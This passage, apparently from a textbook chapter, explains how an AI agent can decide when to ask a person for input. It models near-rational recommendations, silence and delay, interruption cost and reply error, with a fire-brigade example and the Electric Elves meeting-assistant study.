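Another way to manage without records is to assume that the person knows the situation and tends to recommend what is best. Let Q(s, r) be the expected utility of following recommendation r in state s and acting well afterwards. The near-rational model gives each recommendation the probability

P(r | s) = exp(λQ(s, r)) ÷ Σ_r′ exp(λQ(s, r′))

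The rationality coefficient, λ, measures how reliably the person picks the best option. At λ = 0 she picks at random, and as λ grows she comes closer to always choosing the best. For three options worth 5, 4 and 3, a λ of 1 gives probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. *Collaborative Decision Making Using Action Suggestions* (Asmar and Kochenderfer, 2022) uses the formula to turn a person's suggestion into evidence about a hidden state. Many researchers call the model Boltzmann rationality and write β for λ. According to *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026), it remains the standard model of human choice in work on training AI systems from human feedback, usually with one fixed coefficient to cover all the noise.

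If the bridge stands, Q is −10 for Route 1 and −25 for Route 2. With λ = 0.1 per minute, someone who knows this recommends Route 1 with probability

e^(−1) ÷ (e^(−1) + e^(−2.5)) = 0.82

If the bridge has collapsed, the better route is again 15 minutes faster, so she recommends Route 2 with the same probability, 0.82. At λ = 0.2, she recommends the better route with probability 0.95.

The agent uses these figures as P(r | θ) when it averages over its belief. At λ = 0.1, it expects to hear "Route 1" with probability 0.6 × 0.82 + 0.4 × 0.18 = 0.56. If it follows her recommendation, the journey takes 18.7 minutes on average, so asking is worth 3.3 minutes.

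The predicted probabilities depend only on the difference between the options, and large mistakes are rarer than small ones. At λ = 0.1, the person picks the better of two routes with probability 0.52 if they differ by one minute, and 0.998 if they differ by an hour. Asmar and Kochenderfer also tried a simpler rule, in which the person picks the best option with a fixed probability and otherwise chooses at random among the rest. The rules can give identical probabilities for the two routes, because the gap is 15 minutes whether or not the bridge stands. On a journey where the gap varied, the simpler rule would make an hour-long mistake as likely as a one-minute mistake.

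*Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (Pitis, 2026) gives a mathematical argument for the exponential form. Pitis assumes that the ratio between the probabilities of two options depends only on the difference between their values, whatever other options are available. With three routes, the ratio for the first and second, multiplied by the ratio for the second and third, must equal the ratio for the first and third. The differences in value add while the ratios multiply, so if better options must also be more probable, the function has to be exponential. The argument doesn't work with only two options, because any increasing function of the difference would then meet the assumption. Pitis also offers his axioms as a standard for how an artificial agent should choose, so they are not evidence about how commanders behave.

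Since λ multiplies utility, its value depends on the units of utility. A λ of 0.1 per minute is the same as 6 per hour. Pitis notes that we can infer only the product of λ and the scale of the utilities from choices, so a designer cannot take a λ from an experiment scored in points and use it for minutes.

The formula also predicts poorly when the list of options contains near-duplicates. Suppose the agent lists Route 1 twice, once for each lane of the bridge. If the bridge has collapsed, the predicted probability that the person recommends Route 2 drops from 0.82 to 0.69, although her actual choice hasn't changed. Pitis describes an established remedy, the nested logit model, which groups similar options and treats the choice between groups separately from the choice within each group.

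A more basic problem is that the agent usually has to calculate Q from its own knowledge and goals. Asmar and Kochenderfer explicitly assume that the person and the agent want the same thing. Suppose the commander has the half-hour deadline from the earlier example. If the bridge stands, both routes suit her equally well and she recommends each half the time. Asking her then saves 1.2 minutes, but an agent that assumes she cares about every minute expects to save 3.3. She may also not know the state of the bridge. If she has only the agent's own belief of 0.6, she expects the routes to differ by three minutes and recommends Route 1 with probability 0.57 whether the bridge stands or not. Her recommendation then provides no evidence about the bridge, yet the agent would treat "Route 2" as 4.5 times more likely if the bridge had fallen than if it stood.

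People also make the same mistake repeatedly. Laidlaw and Dragan describe someone who walks to work by route A four days in a row although route B is shorter. The near-rational model still predicts route B for the fifth day, because it treats each choice as independent. When they tested this model on records of people playing Overcooked, a cooking game for two players, it predicted the players' actions no better than chance in all three kitchens. Their alternative assumes that a person chooses a whole policy near-rationally and then sticks to it, so each action is evidence about the next. It predicted play almost as well as a model trained on records of other people playing. *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance* similarly uses a prior that favours policies close to the best one, and reports that an assistant can learn a user's habits quickly if the user is close to rational.

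How much damage a wrong model does depends on the kind of error. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) proves that inferring people's goals from their behaviour tolerates many departures from the truth if the model assumes near-rational choice, but none if it assumes perfect choice. *Human irrationality* (2021) finds that wrongly assuming near-rational choice impaired a robot's inferences about goals far more than irrationality did when the robot modelled it correctly. One of its examples of irrationality is a person who sees only a few steps ahead. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) points to other models, the random-utility models common in marketing research, in which a person adds a random error to the utility of each option and then picks the highest.

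Overestimating λ can be much worse than underestimating it. Asmar and Kochenderfer (2025), in *Learning to Trust*, simulated a robot that collects rocks of unknown quality and can give up one point for a suggestion. Without suggestions, it scored 10.2 points per trial. A robot that assumed λ = 5 scored 11.5 if this was correct, but 3.2 if the suggestions were random. A robot that assumed λ = 1 never asked, so at worst it missed a gain of 1.6 points. An agent can also treat λ as unknown and learn it from experience.

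In another simulation from the same paper, the agent chased a moving target it could not see. The suggestions came from a crude rule that gave a direction only when the target was close to certain walls. A near-rational person would not behave this way, but the agent still interpreted the suggestions with the near-rational formula. It scored between −7.4 and −9.1, compared with −10.8 for an agent without suggestions. The rule was limited but not misleading, so this was an easier test than one in which a commander has a fixed preference for the wrong road.

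### When the reply model contradicts the belief

The sum over replies uses the probabilities of the replies, and the term subtracted from it uses the probabilities of the facts. If the agent gets these two sets of probabilities from separate sources, they can be inconsistent.

Suppose the agent's belief is 0.6 and it regards the person as accurate, but a separately built reply model gives "good" a probability of 0.9. The agent then expects a journey of 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 25 = 11.5 minutes after the call and 22 minutes without it, so it values the call at 10.5 minutes instead of 6. If the reply model gives "good" a probability of 0.2, the expected journey after the call is 22 minutes and the call's value is zero. If the probability is m, the agent values the call at 15m − 3 minutes, which is correct only if m is 0.6.

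Some of these results are visibly wrong. A value of 10.5 minutes is above the six-minute limit for this belief, and an m of 0.1 gives −1.5 minutes, which is impossible for a free reply that the agent may ignore. But an m of 0.4, also wrong, gives a plausible 3 minutes, so the agent needs to check directly whether the updated beliefs, weighted by the reply model's probabilities, average to its present belief. After an accurate reply the updated belief is 1 or 0, so the average is m, which matches the present belief only if m is 0.6.

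In the notation of Wilder and colleagues, the test is whether Σ_r p_β(r | x) p_γ(y | r, x) equals p_α(y | x). Neither training the three models separately nor calibrating them guarantees this. Suppose half the city's bridges are new and half are old, and that 90% of the new ones and 30% of the old ones are standing. The reply model uses the bridge's age and gives "good" a probability of 0.9 for new bridges and 0.3 for old ones. The belief ignores age and is always 0.6. Both are calibrated, since 60% of all the bridges are standing.

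| Bridge | Value the agent calculates | Minutes the call really saves this agent |
|---|---|---|
| New | 10.5 | 1.5 |
| Old | 1.5 | 10.5 |

If a call costs four minutes, the agent asks about the new bridges and drives onto the old ones without asking.

Logged replies can show which part is wrong. The agent collects past calls in which the reply model gave "good" a similar probability, and counts how often the person said it. If that probability was 0.9 and only six out of ten people said "good", the model is probably wrong, because a result that low would occur only about 1% of the time if 0.9 were right. To check the belief as well, the log must record whether each bridge was standing. The table shows what different logs would mean for an agent with a belief of 0.6 and a reply model of 0.9.

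| Person said "good" | Bridge was standing | What is wrong | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% of calls | 60% of calls | The reply model | Recalculate P(r) from the belief |
| 90% of calls | 90% of calls | The belief | Raise the belief to 0.9 |
| 90% of calls | 60% of calls | The assumption that replies are accurate | Estimate P(r \| s) from the log |

The value of asking falls to 1.5 minutes in the second case. It is also 1.5 minutes in the third case if the person always says "good" about a standing bridge, because one call in ten still gets a reliable "bad", which saves 15 minutes.

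The simplest way to prevent the contradiction is to store only the belief and P(r | s), and calculate P(r) from them each time. With learned models, a designer can replace p_α with the average of p_γ over the predicted replies. The value of asking, before subtracting its cost, can then never be negative. But the designer should find out why the two differ before forcing them to agree. In the example of the old and new bridges, the reply model used better information, which would have been lost if its probabilities had been recalculated from the belief. The right repair there is to make the belief depend on the bridge's age too.

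A log contains only the calls the agent chose to make. An agent that wrongly values a type of call at zero will never make one, so it won't collect the replies that would correct the error. To find such errors, the agent has to make some calls at random, including ones it has calculated are not worth making.

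## Silence, delay and the cost of interrupting

A call about the bridge may go unanswered. It also holds up the brigade and takes the person on the other end away from whatever she was doing. With ρ for the probability of a reply, V for its value and c for the cost of the attempt, Fleming and Cohen's rule becomes

net value of asking = ρV − c

An accurate reply about the bridge is worth 6 minutes (V). Suppose the person answers half of all calls, and each attempt delays the brigade by 2 minutes (c) whether she answers or not. Calling has an expected net value of 0.5 × 6 − 2 = 1 minute, so the agent should call. The break-even probability of an answer is c ÷ V = 2 ÷ 6, or one third. If she answers less often than that, the brigade should leave without calling.

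An unanswered call may take longer than an answered one, because the agent lets the phone ring. If an answered call takes 1 minute and an unanswered one takes 3, the average at ρ = 0.5 is still 2 minutes and the net value is still 1. But the break-even probability rises to three eighths, because a lower chance of a reply now also lengthens the average wait.

The wait matters only if it delays the brigade. If both routes begin along the same road, the crew can set off while the agent makes the call, and they lose no time until they reach the point where the routes split.

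### When silence is evidence

So far, we have assumed that the person is as likely to answer if the bridge has collapsed as if it still stands. Silence then leaves the agent's belief at 0.6, and the brigade takes Route 1, as it would have done anyway. But a collapse might also cut the telephone line, or the person might be at the river helping survivors. In that case, silence is evidence that the bridge has collapsed.

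The sum over replies can handle this without a new term if silence is treated as a reply, like "good" and "bad", with a probability for each condition of the bridge. Suppose the person answers with probability 0.7 if the bridge stands and 0.2 if it has collapsed. The overall probability of silence is 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.5, as before. By Bayes' rule, silence lowers the probability that the bridge is standing from 0.6 to 0.18 ÷ 0.5 = 0.36, so the brigade should now take Route 2.

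The next table compares this case with two others. In every row the person answers half of all calls, and what she says is accurate. The values are in minutes, before subtracting the 2 minutes that the call takes.

| Answers if the bridge stands | Answers if it has collapsed | Value if the agent updates on silence | Value if it ignores silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 3 | 3 |
| 0.7 | 0.2 | 3.3 | 1.2 |
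| 0.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 4.8 |

An agent that ignores silence expects to gain 3 minutes in all three cases. When the person seldom answers if the bridge has collapsed, the agent gains only 1.2 minutes, and once the time spent calling is subtracted, it is 0.8 minutes worse off than if it had not called. In the last row, silence suggests the bridge is intact, and ignoring it does no harm because the brigade was going to take Route 1 anyway.

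If the agent responds to silence by taking Route 1, the call can save time only when the bridge has collapsed and the person says so. The agent therefore needs to know how often people reply when the bridge has collapsed, rather than how often they reply overall.

Silence can also be evidence that the person is busy. Jung assumes that a relaxed medical expert ignores 10% of requests for help and a busy one ignores 30%. If the agent thought the expert equally likely to be relaxed or busy, one unanswered request would raise the probability that she is busy to 0.75. Jung also assumes that a relaxed expert agrees to help 45% of the time and a busy one 10%, so the silence would lower the chance that she agrees to the next request from about 28% to 19%.

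### The first version of the Electric Elves

The Electric Elves project at the University of Southern California had to handle unanswered questions every day. Each member of the research group had a software assistant called Friday, which rescheduled meetings when its user was late, volunteered her for presentations, ordered her lunch and posted her location on a web page. Friday could contact her through a dialog box on her computer, a mobile phone or a handheld organiser. Most often, it had to judge whether she would arrive at a meeting on time. She could usually judge this better than Friday could, but if it asked her and she didn't reply, her colleagues were left waiting in the meeting room.

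The first version of Friday, which Scerri and colleagues describe, learned from examples. It recorded a dozen attributes of each situation, then asked its user what to do and whether it should make such decisions alone in future. A standard learning algorithm turned her answers into two decision trees, which are sets of branching rules. One tree chose an action and the other determined whether to ask first. If it had to ask, Friday waited indefinitely for a reply, so people turned up to meetings that nobody had confirmed or moved.

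The researchers then added a time limit. If the user did not respond within five minutes, Friday made the decision itself. Once this version was running day and night, it made some dramatic mistakes:

- One Friday cancelled Tambe's meeting with the director of his division, because it had generalised too far from its training examples.
- Another cancelled the group's weekly research meeting when the time limit forced it to choose.
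- A third postponed the same meeting almost 50 times, by five minutes each time.
- Tambe's Friday volunteered him for a presentation he did not want to give, again after the time limit had run out.

The time limit prevented endless waiting, but it treated every decision alike. After five minutes of silence, Friday would cancel a meeting as readily as delay it briefly, although a wrong cancellation does far more damage. The 50 postponements had a different cause. Each followed a rule that Friday had learned correctly, but the rule did not account for the nuisance of earlier postponements.

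### Putting a price on waiting

Scerri and colleagues replaced the learned rules with a calculation of expected utility that has four inputs: the expected quality of each person or program's decision, the probability that each will respond by a given time, the harm of leaving the decision unmade, and the harm and effect of postponing the deadline. The quality of a decision can change over time. For example, as a meeting approaches, a user knows better whether she will be on time.

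Let f(t) be the probability density of a reply at time t. Let EQ(t) be the expected quality of a decision made then, and W(t) the cost that the team has incurred by waiting until then. If the agent hands over the decision and waits for as long as it takes, its expected utility is

EU = ∫₀^∞ f(t) [EQ(t) − W(t)] dt

The integral is a sum over all the moments at which a reply could arrive, each weighted by its probability. If the agent plans to take the decision back at time T, the integral stops at T, and a separate term covers the case where the person has still not replied:

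EU = ∫₀ᵀ f(t) [EQ_person(t) − W(t)] dt + P(no reply by T) × [EQ_agent(T) − W(T)]

For the brigade, EQ_person is −16 and EQ_agent is −22, and each minute of waiting costs one minute. (With an accurate person, it makes no difference whether she reports on the bridge or picks the route.) Suppose that replies arrive at a constant rate with an average wait of m minutes, so that a reply is as likely in the next minute as it was in the first. The expected time until the brigade reaches the fire, including the wait, is then

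16 + m + (6 − m) e^(−T/m)

If m is 4, this total falls from 22 minutes at T = 0 towards 20 as T grows, so the agent should stay on the line until the person answers. If m is 8, the total rises with T, so the agent should not call at all. Calling saves time only if m is less than 6 minutes, the amount by which an answer shortens the journey.

Scerri and colleagues prove a general version of this. The agent should eventually take the decision back if the expected cost of waiting longer ever exceeds the person's advantage in decision quality. If the reply rate is constant and the wait cost does not accelerate, an agent that was right to ask should never stop waiting, because its prospects are the same after an hour of silence as at the start. In a meeting room the cost does accelerate, because people become more impatient the longer they wait. A plan for a meeting should therefore nearly always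 end with the agent making the decision.

Silence usually makes a reply less likely, so the constant reply rate is only a convenient assumption. Suppose there is an even chance that the person is near her phone, and that if she is, she takes one minute on average to answer. After 1.6 minutes without an answer, the chance that she is there has fallen to one in six. Since a reply would save 6 minutes, each further minute of waiting would now save no more than a minute on average, so the agent should hang up. This plan saves 1.2 minutes on average compared with leaving at once. An agent that kept assuming a constant rate would hold the brigade at the station indefinitely if no reply came.

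### Buying time

Friday could postpone the event, which a fire brigade cannot do. If it moves a meeting back by 15 minutes, the wait cost over the next few minutes is low, because being undecided 15 minutes before a meeting does less harm than being undecided while everyone waits. The postponement carries a fixed penalty for disrupting the team's schedules.

Postponing is most useful when the chance of a reply is neither very low nor very high, because extra time does not help if the user is out of contact or about to answer anyway. Scerri and colleagues also prove that, for any number of postponements, some combination of reply probabilities, wait costs and decision qualities makes that number optimal.

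In randomly generated teams of 3 to 25 decision-makers, the best plan involved more than one transfer of control in 70% of cases. When the cost of waiting rose very slowly, the agent could usually hand the decision to the best decision-maker and leave it there. When the cost rose quickly, the agent usually gave that person a brief chance to respond and then took over. The longest plans, with up to eight steps, occurred when the cost rose at a moderate rate.

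### Asking as an action in the MDP

Scerri and colleagues turned the calculation into an MDP to choose among such plans while a user moves around. Each state includes who has control of the decision, whether anyone has responded, the time relative to the meeting, the user's location and the status of the meeting. Time runs in small steps, and each meeting has 2,800 states. Friday can ask the user, wait, postpone the meeting, or announce that the user will or will not attend.

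After "ask", the user either replies in the next time step, which settles the decision, or does not, and Friday has to choose again with less time left. The probability of a reply is the share of the response-time distribution that falls within that step. The model treats any reply as correct.

The reward function combines the values of a user's reply, the meeting and the user's presence at it with penalties for making colleagues wait, moving the meeting and sending the question. A message to a mobile phone carries a larger penalty than a dialog box on a computer screen. The penalty for a fourth postponement effectively forbids it, which rules out a repeat of the 50 delays. A standard algorithm works out the best action in every state. In one class of meetings, for example, Friday asks the user, waits if she doesn't respond, and may later postpone the meeting by 15 minutes on its own authority.

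The researchers varied the penalties and counted the states in which the resulting policy was to ask the user. As the penalty for moving a meeting rose, the number of these states first increased and then fell. When the penalty is low, Friday can guess without risking much, and when it is very high, Friday can be confident that it should leave the meeting where it is. Asking is most useful in between, where either choice could be a serious mistake. The number of states in which Friday asked also dropped sharply once the average response time passed a threshold, which was longer when the penalty for asking was low. The brigade's 6-minute limit is a small example of such a threshold.

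### Seven months of meetings

Ten members of the group used the system heavily between June and December 2000. The agents monitored nearly 700 meetings, fewer than 20 for some users and more than 250 for others. About half of most users' meetings were delayed or cancelled, and in most cases Friday made at least half the delays without being told to. Scerri and colleagues report that the agents never repeated the serious mistakes of the first version. The remaining errors were typically minor, such as asking a user a few minutes earlier than necessary. Some users began to arrive at meetings a minute or two early in case Friday decided they were late.

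This is good evidence that the new version was usable, but weaker evidence for any particular part of it. The researchers were among the users, they did not run the two versions side by side, and the versions differed in several ways. They also acknowledge that users' opinions are too subjective to show whether a decision was the best one.

They also calculated the expected utility of several simple plans, assuming that the user stays in one place. The values in the next table are model calculations, not measurements from the group's meetings. The model uses estimated response times, exponentially rising wait costs and constant decision quality.

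| Meeting and user's location | Decide alone | Ask and wait indefinitely | Ask, then decide | Ask, postpone, then decide | Plan the MDP followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, in office | 14.8 | −277 | 41.9 | 42.05 | Postpone twice, ask, postpone, decide |
| Small, away from department | 14.8 | −6 × 10⁷ | 31.4 | 28.0 | Postpone twice, ask, decide |
| Small, at meeting place | 14.8 | −2 × 10⁵ | 39.2 | 39.1 | Ask, decide |
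| Large, in office | 14.6 | −7 × 10¹² | 30.74 | 30.65 | Postpone twice, ask, decide |
| Large, away from department | 14.6 | −2 × 10¹⁷ | 14.6 | 7.7 | Postpone twice, ask, decide |
| Large, at meeting place | 14.5 | −7 × 10¹⁴ | 25.1 | 23.5 | Ask, decide |

When the user is in her office and has an active role in a small meeting, asking her before deciding is worth 27.1 units more than deciding alone. When she is away from the department and has a passive role in a large meeting, asking adds nothing. The researchers estimated that users took five minutes on average to answer a dialog box but an hour to answer a message on a handheld organiser, which is too long to keep a large meeting waiting.

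The enormous negative numbers arise because the cost of waiting grows exponentially. Their sizes mean little, since a good decision is worth about 40 units and no meeting can do 10¹⁷ units of harm. The first version waited indefinitely, and the figures do show that an agent must never do this under the exponential assumption.

Scerri and colleagues point out that the MDP's plans closely match the plans with the highest values, except for the postponements before the first question, which the simpler model doesn't capture. The match shows that the MDP carries out the theory as intended, but because both calculations used similar assumptions, it doesn't confirm that users took five minutes to reply or that waiting did as much harm as the researchers assumed.

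Some of the group's decisions also didn't need an MDP. The system held auctions to choose who would present at research meetings, and the wait costs and bid patterns hardly changed from one auction to the next. The researchers replaced the MDP for closing auctions with three lines of code that waited for the human team leader and then decided. On the records of three past auctions, both versions closed the bidding at similar times.

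### The burden on the person

Friday's cost for asking depended on the device it used, but not on how many questions it had already asked that day. In the Waterloo theses, the cost grows with recent interruptions. Fleming's version, as Jung describes it, adds up how bothersome the past interactions were, with older ones counting for less. As this total grows, the cost of the next question rises steeply for an unwilling user and at a slowing rate for a willing one.

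Cheng kept this structure and simplified the arithmetic. The cost of interrupting someone who has had no earlier questions is the product of three factors:

initial cost = unwillingness × attention × difficulty

Jung lists the values that Cheng suggested. Unwillingness is 0.5 for a willing person, 1 for a neutral one and 2 for an unwilling one. Attention is 0.75 if the person is relaxed, 1 if neutral and 1.25 if busy. Difficulty is 5 for an easy question, 10 for a medium one and 20 for a hard one. Each earlier question adds its difficulty multiplied by 0.9ᵗ, where t is the number of time steps since the agent asked it. The sum of these terms is the "bother so far", B, and

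bother cost = initial cost + Bᵏ

where k is 0.75 for a willing person, 1 for a neutral one and 1.25 for an unwilling one.

Suppose the agent has a medium question for a busy commander and has asked her two such questions, one and five time steps ago. Then B is 10 × 0.9 + 10 × 0.9⁵ = 14.9.

| Commander | Bother cost of a first question | Bother cost after two recent questions |
|---|---|---|
| Willing | 6.3 | 13.8 |
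| Neutral | 12.5 | 27.4 |
| Unwilling | 25.0 | 54.3 |

In Cheng's model, a plan's expected utility is the average, over its possible endings, of decision quality minus wait cost and bother cost. Bother cost adds up with each interruption, so a plan that asks Bob and then turns to Ed incurs the bother cost of both requests on the branch where Bob stays silent.

Jung adapted the model to a hospital emergency room, where a program looks for a specialist to take over a patient's care. The question is always the same, so its difficulty is fixed. The possible responses are yes, no and silence. After silence, the program tries the next specialist on its list. After a refusal, or at the end of the list, it makes a new plan using updated information about who is busy. Jung assumes that doctors who know little about the patient's condition are less willing to help, so unwillingness is the attention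 factor plus 0.25 for a doctor with little relevant expertise, or minus 0.25 for an expert.

This change counts attention twice, because the initial cost multiplies unwillingness by attention again. At a difficulty of 15, the value Jung uses in his examples, the initial cost is 5.6 for a relaxed expert and 28.1 for a busy doctor with little expertise. The printed formula for a refusal also includes the expected quality of the refusing doctor's decision, although Jung explains that no decision is made at that point. Taken literally, the formula would overstate the value of asking people who are likely to refuse. Jung tested the model with worked examples and simulations, not in a hospital.

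Neither model gives the value of a unit of bother in minutes, and the brigade's agent needs this number. Its call has a net value of 1 minute before bother is counted. For the willing commander who was recently asked two questions, the call is worth making only if a unit of bother is equivalent to less than about 4 seconds of delay at the fire. For the unwilling commander, the limit is about 1 second.

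### When people accept an interruption

People can also refuse a request, which gives some evidence of how much they think they lose by being interrupted. Kamar and Grosz (2007) designed a board game to study this in *Applying MDP Approaches for Estimating Outcome of Interaction in Collaborative Human-Computer Settings*. A person and a computer agent each chase a moving goal and share a score. The person can see the whole board, but the agent loses track of its own goal after the start and can interrupt the person to find out where it is. If the person accepts, both lose a turn.

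An interruption in this game therefore loses a move, and that loss is measured in the same units as the benefit. Kamar and Grosz define the value of an interruption as the change in the person's expected result, which is always negative, plus the change in the agent's. The calculation assumes a perfectly rational person, so they describe the calculated value as an upper limit on the value of interrupting a real player.

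Kamar, Gal and Grosz (2013), in *Modeling Information Exchange Opportunities for Effective Human-Computer Teamwork*, then observed how 26 people responded to interruptions. Each person played 25 to 35 ten-round games, with one interruption per game. The researchers varied the round in which the interruption came and its benefit to the shared score. In some games they told the player that the partner was another person, although it was always the computer. To get the highest score, a player should have accepted every interruption with a positive benefit and refused the rest.

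| Benefit to the shared score | Accepted from a "computer" in rounds 3, 5 and 7 | Accepted from a "person" in rounds 3, 5 and 7 |
|---|---|---|
| −1.5 | 16%, 16%, 41% | 0%, 11%, 44% |
| 1.0 | 27%, 70%, 81% | 72%, 94%, 100% |
| 3.5 | 91%, 97%, 79% | 91%, 94%, 88% |
| 6.0 | 91%, 95%, 95% | 100%, 88%, 100% |

Players accepted most requests with a clear benefit, whoever they thought was asking. When the benefit was 1.0, they were much more willing to help if they thought the request came from a person rather than a computer. They also accepted more of the doubtful requests late in the game, including harmful ones. Kamar and colleagues attribute this to interruptions setting back the player's own task less as the game went on. The effect on a player's own task predicted acceptance better than the effect on the agent's task, even though only the total counted towards the score.

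An agent that computes ρV − c usually estimates the three numbers separately. In this experiment ρ and c were related, because the player was more likely to refuse an interruption when it disrupted her more. An agent that assumes a constant reply probability will therefore overestimate the value of asking at bad moments and underestimate it at good ones.

Refusals can also help the agent, because the player knows things that the agent does not. Suppose that in round 5 the agent thinks its request is equally likely to be worth 1.0 or −1.5 points. If the player always accepted, the request would lose 0.25 points on average. At the acceptance rates for a "computer" partner, it gains 0.5 × 0.70 × 1.0 − 0.5 × 0.16 × 1.5 = 0.23 points, because players turn down most of the harmful requests. This works only because a refused request loses no points in the game, whereas a fire brigade that waits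 two minutes for a refusal has lost that time.

Kamar and colleagues also tried to predict each response. Always guessing the more common response was right 71% of the time, and assuming that players accept whenever the total benefit is positive was right 82% of the time. A combination of general and personal models, trained on the players' past choices, reached 88%. A designer who can calculate the benefit of a question can therefore predict fairly well whether people will accept it, at least when they can see that benefit. But because each game had only one interruption, the experiment could not show how acceptance changes when the agent keeps asking, which the Waterloo models are meant to capture.

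### Which costs a designer can measure

Of the drawbacks of asking, lost time is the easiest to measure. A log of past calls shows what proportion people answered and how long they took, and the brigade can time its own delays. The log can show whether silence is evidence about the bridge only if it also records the bridge's true condition for unanswered calls. An experiment can measure how much an interruption slows a person down, as the lost turn does in the board game.

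The researchers chose the weights in Electric Elves mostly by judgement, including how bad it is to keep colleagues waiting compared with moving a meeting, and how much a meeting is worth without one of its participants. They recalculated the policy with other weights to see how much these choices mattered. Small changes around the chosen values made little difference, but the policy was much less stable in some other ranges, particularly for the value of a meeting without the user. A test like this shows whether an error in a weight would change the agent's behaviour, but not which weight is right.

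Users could also override the weights. Some of them forbade Friday to move meetings to lunchtime, and others required it to ask them in certain situations. Such a rule lets a user express what she knows about her own habits without putting a number on it. Combining the ten distinct rules that users had set eliminated 1,180 of 2,760 states from consideration. Friday still had to use the calculation to choose among the many remaining plans.

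The numbers for bother have the least support. Jung presents Cheng's values and his own as suggestions, and says the program could update some of the response probabilities by tracking how people behave. Part of the harm of bothering people should show up in such records, because people who are tired of questions stop answering them. Suppose each call lowers the commander's future reply rate from 0.50 to 0.49. Every later call then loses 0.01 × 6 = 0.06 minutes of expected benefit, so 50 later calls lose 3 minutes, three times the net value of the call that caused the loss.

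This covers only the harm to the brigade. Someone still has to judge how much the commander's irritation and the work she puts aside to answer matter. The designer can make that easier by working out the break-even point first. Here the net value is 1 minute before counting the bother, so the commander only has to say whether taking such a call is worse than the brigade arriving one minute later.

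## Assuming that the reply is accurate

A reply about the bridge is worth 6 minutes only if it is true. Designers of programs that ask people for input often assume that replies are true. When the program Friday asked its user about a meeting, Scerri and colleagues assumed that her answer was correct. In their model, if she asked for a 15-minute delay, she would arrive on time for the new slot, with no chance of her arriving after 20 minutes instead.

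In the researchers' general theory, the expected quality of a person's decision can be low, and an agent that hands over a decision has no guarantee of how good it will be. They introduced the assumption that replies are accurate when they turned the theory into a working model of meetings.

### What the assumption does to the sum

An accurate reply matches the truth, or the decision that is in fact best, every time. In the reply model, P(r | θ) is then 1 for the reply that matches θ and 0 for all the others. The probability of each reply equals the agent's belief in the matching fact, and after the reply the agent is certain. The value of asking becomes

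Σ_θ b(θ) max_a U(a, θ) − max_a Σ_θ b(θ) U(a, θ)

which is the expected value of perfect information. Nothing in it refers to the person. For the bridge it gives −16 − (−22) = 6 minutes, whether the agent calls an engineer on the riverbank or a clerk who last saw the river yesterday.

Assuming that the reply is accurate saves the designer a lot of measurement, because it leaves no reply probabilities to estimate. Without this assumption, a full reply model with n possible facts and n possible replies has n(n − 1) probabilities to estimate. That is two for the bridge and twelve for a meeting whose attendee may be on time, 15 minutes late, 30 minutes late or absent. To estimate those twelve, the designer must record both what each user said and when she arrived.

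Assuming that the reply is accurate also makes planning simpler. In the MDP that Scerri and colleagues built, a state in which the user has replied is terminal, so the agent never has to consider what to do about a doubtful answer. The brigade agent's belief about the bridge is 0.6 before the call and either 0 or 1 after it, so a second opinion has no value. If replies could be wrong, the belief after the call could be anywhere between 0 and 1, and the agent would have to decide whether to check the answer or ask someone else.

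The assumption is fairly reasonable for meetings, because a user knows her own plans and a small error in her estimate leaves her colleagues waiting only a few minutes. It is harder to defend when the question is about something the person may not have seen.

### The error rate

Suppose that the reply about the bridge is wrong with probability ε, whether the bridge stands or not. If the agent follows the reply, each error puts the brigade on the slower road, which adds 15 minutes in either case. The average journey is therefore 16 + 15ε minutes, and compared with the 22 minutes of acting now,

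value of following the reply = 6 − 15ε

An agent that knows ε can do better than one that follows every reply. At ε = 0.2, "good" raises its belief from 0.6 to 0.86 and "bad" lowers it to 0.27, so the agent follows the reply. At ε = 0.5, the belief stays at 0.6 after either reply, so the agent ignores the person and takes Route 1. If ε is above 0.6, the agent should do the opposite of what the person says.

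| Error rate ε | Value the agent expects if it assumes accuracy | Value it gets by following the reply | Value to an agent that knows ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 0.2 | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| 0.4 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 6 | −1.5 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 6 | −6 | 3 |

The values in the last column are never negative, because the agent can always discard the reply. They exclude the time spent calling, so when the net value of a call is small, even a low error rate can eliminate it. If the person answers half of all calls and each attempt takes 2 minutes, a call has a net value of 1 minute when replies are accurate. If a fraction ε of replies are wrong, the net value is 0.5 × (6 − 15ε) − 2 = 1 − 7.5ε, which reaches zero when about 13% of replies are wrong. Above that rate, an agent that assumes replies are accurate would keep calling even though each call loses time on average.

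An agent that assumes every reply is accurate can also call the wrong person. Suppose a clerk answers within 1 minute and is wrong 30% of the time, while an engineer takes 2 minutes and is wrong 5% of the time. After subtracting the wait, the clerk's reply is worth 0.5 minutes and the engineer's is worth 3.25 minutes. But the agent ignores the difference in accuracy and values the replies at 5 and 4 minutes, so it calls the clerk.

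A single error rate is enough here only because both mistakes add 15 minutes. If Route 1 took 60 minutes after a collapse, an agent without a reply would choose Route 2, and an accurate reply would save 9 minutes on average. Replies from someone who was wrong 20% of the time would save 6 minutes if she only ever erred by calling a good bridge collapsed, but only 2 minutes if she only ever erred by calling a collapsed bridge good.

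### Why replies are wrong

How an agent should respond to errors depends on their cause. A person may not know the facts, misread the question, change her mind later, or lie.

Suppose she knows the state of the bridge 60% of the time and otherwise flips a coin. Her error rate is 0.2, so following her saves 3 minutes. If she could say "I don't know" instead of guessing, the agent would take Route 1 in those cases, and the call would save 0.6 × 6 = 3.6 minutes. Allowing that answer therefore saves another 0.6 minutes, even though she is no better informed. *RIAACT*, a paper by Schurr, Marecki and Tambe about teams of people and software agents, describes a commander who may have the best overall view of a disaster but no timely and accurate picture of what each fire engine faces. Such a commander may be unaware of what she is missing, which makes it harder for her to say "I don't know."

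Someone who misreads the question may give a true answer about a different bridge. If that bridge has the same 0.6 chance of standing and its condition is unrelated, her reply tells the agent nothing about the bridge it asked about, and following it makes the journey 1.2 minutes longer on average. When this happens in a fifth of calls, the value of asking drops from 6 minutes to about 4.6. The agent needs to name the bridge more clearly or ask her which one she means. Calling someone with more expertise or repeating the question in the same words wouldn't help.

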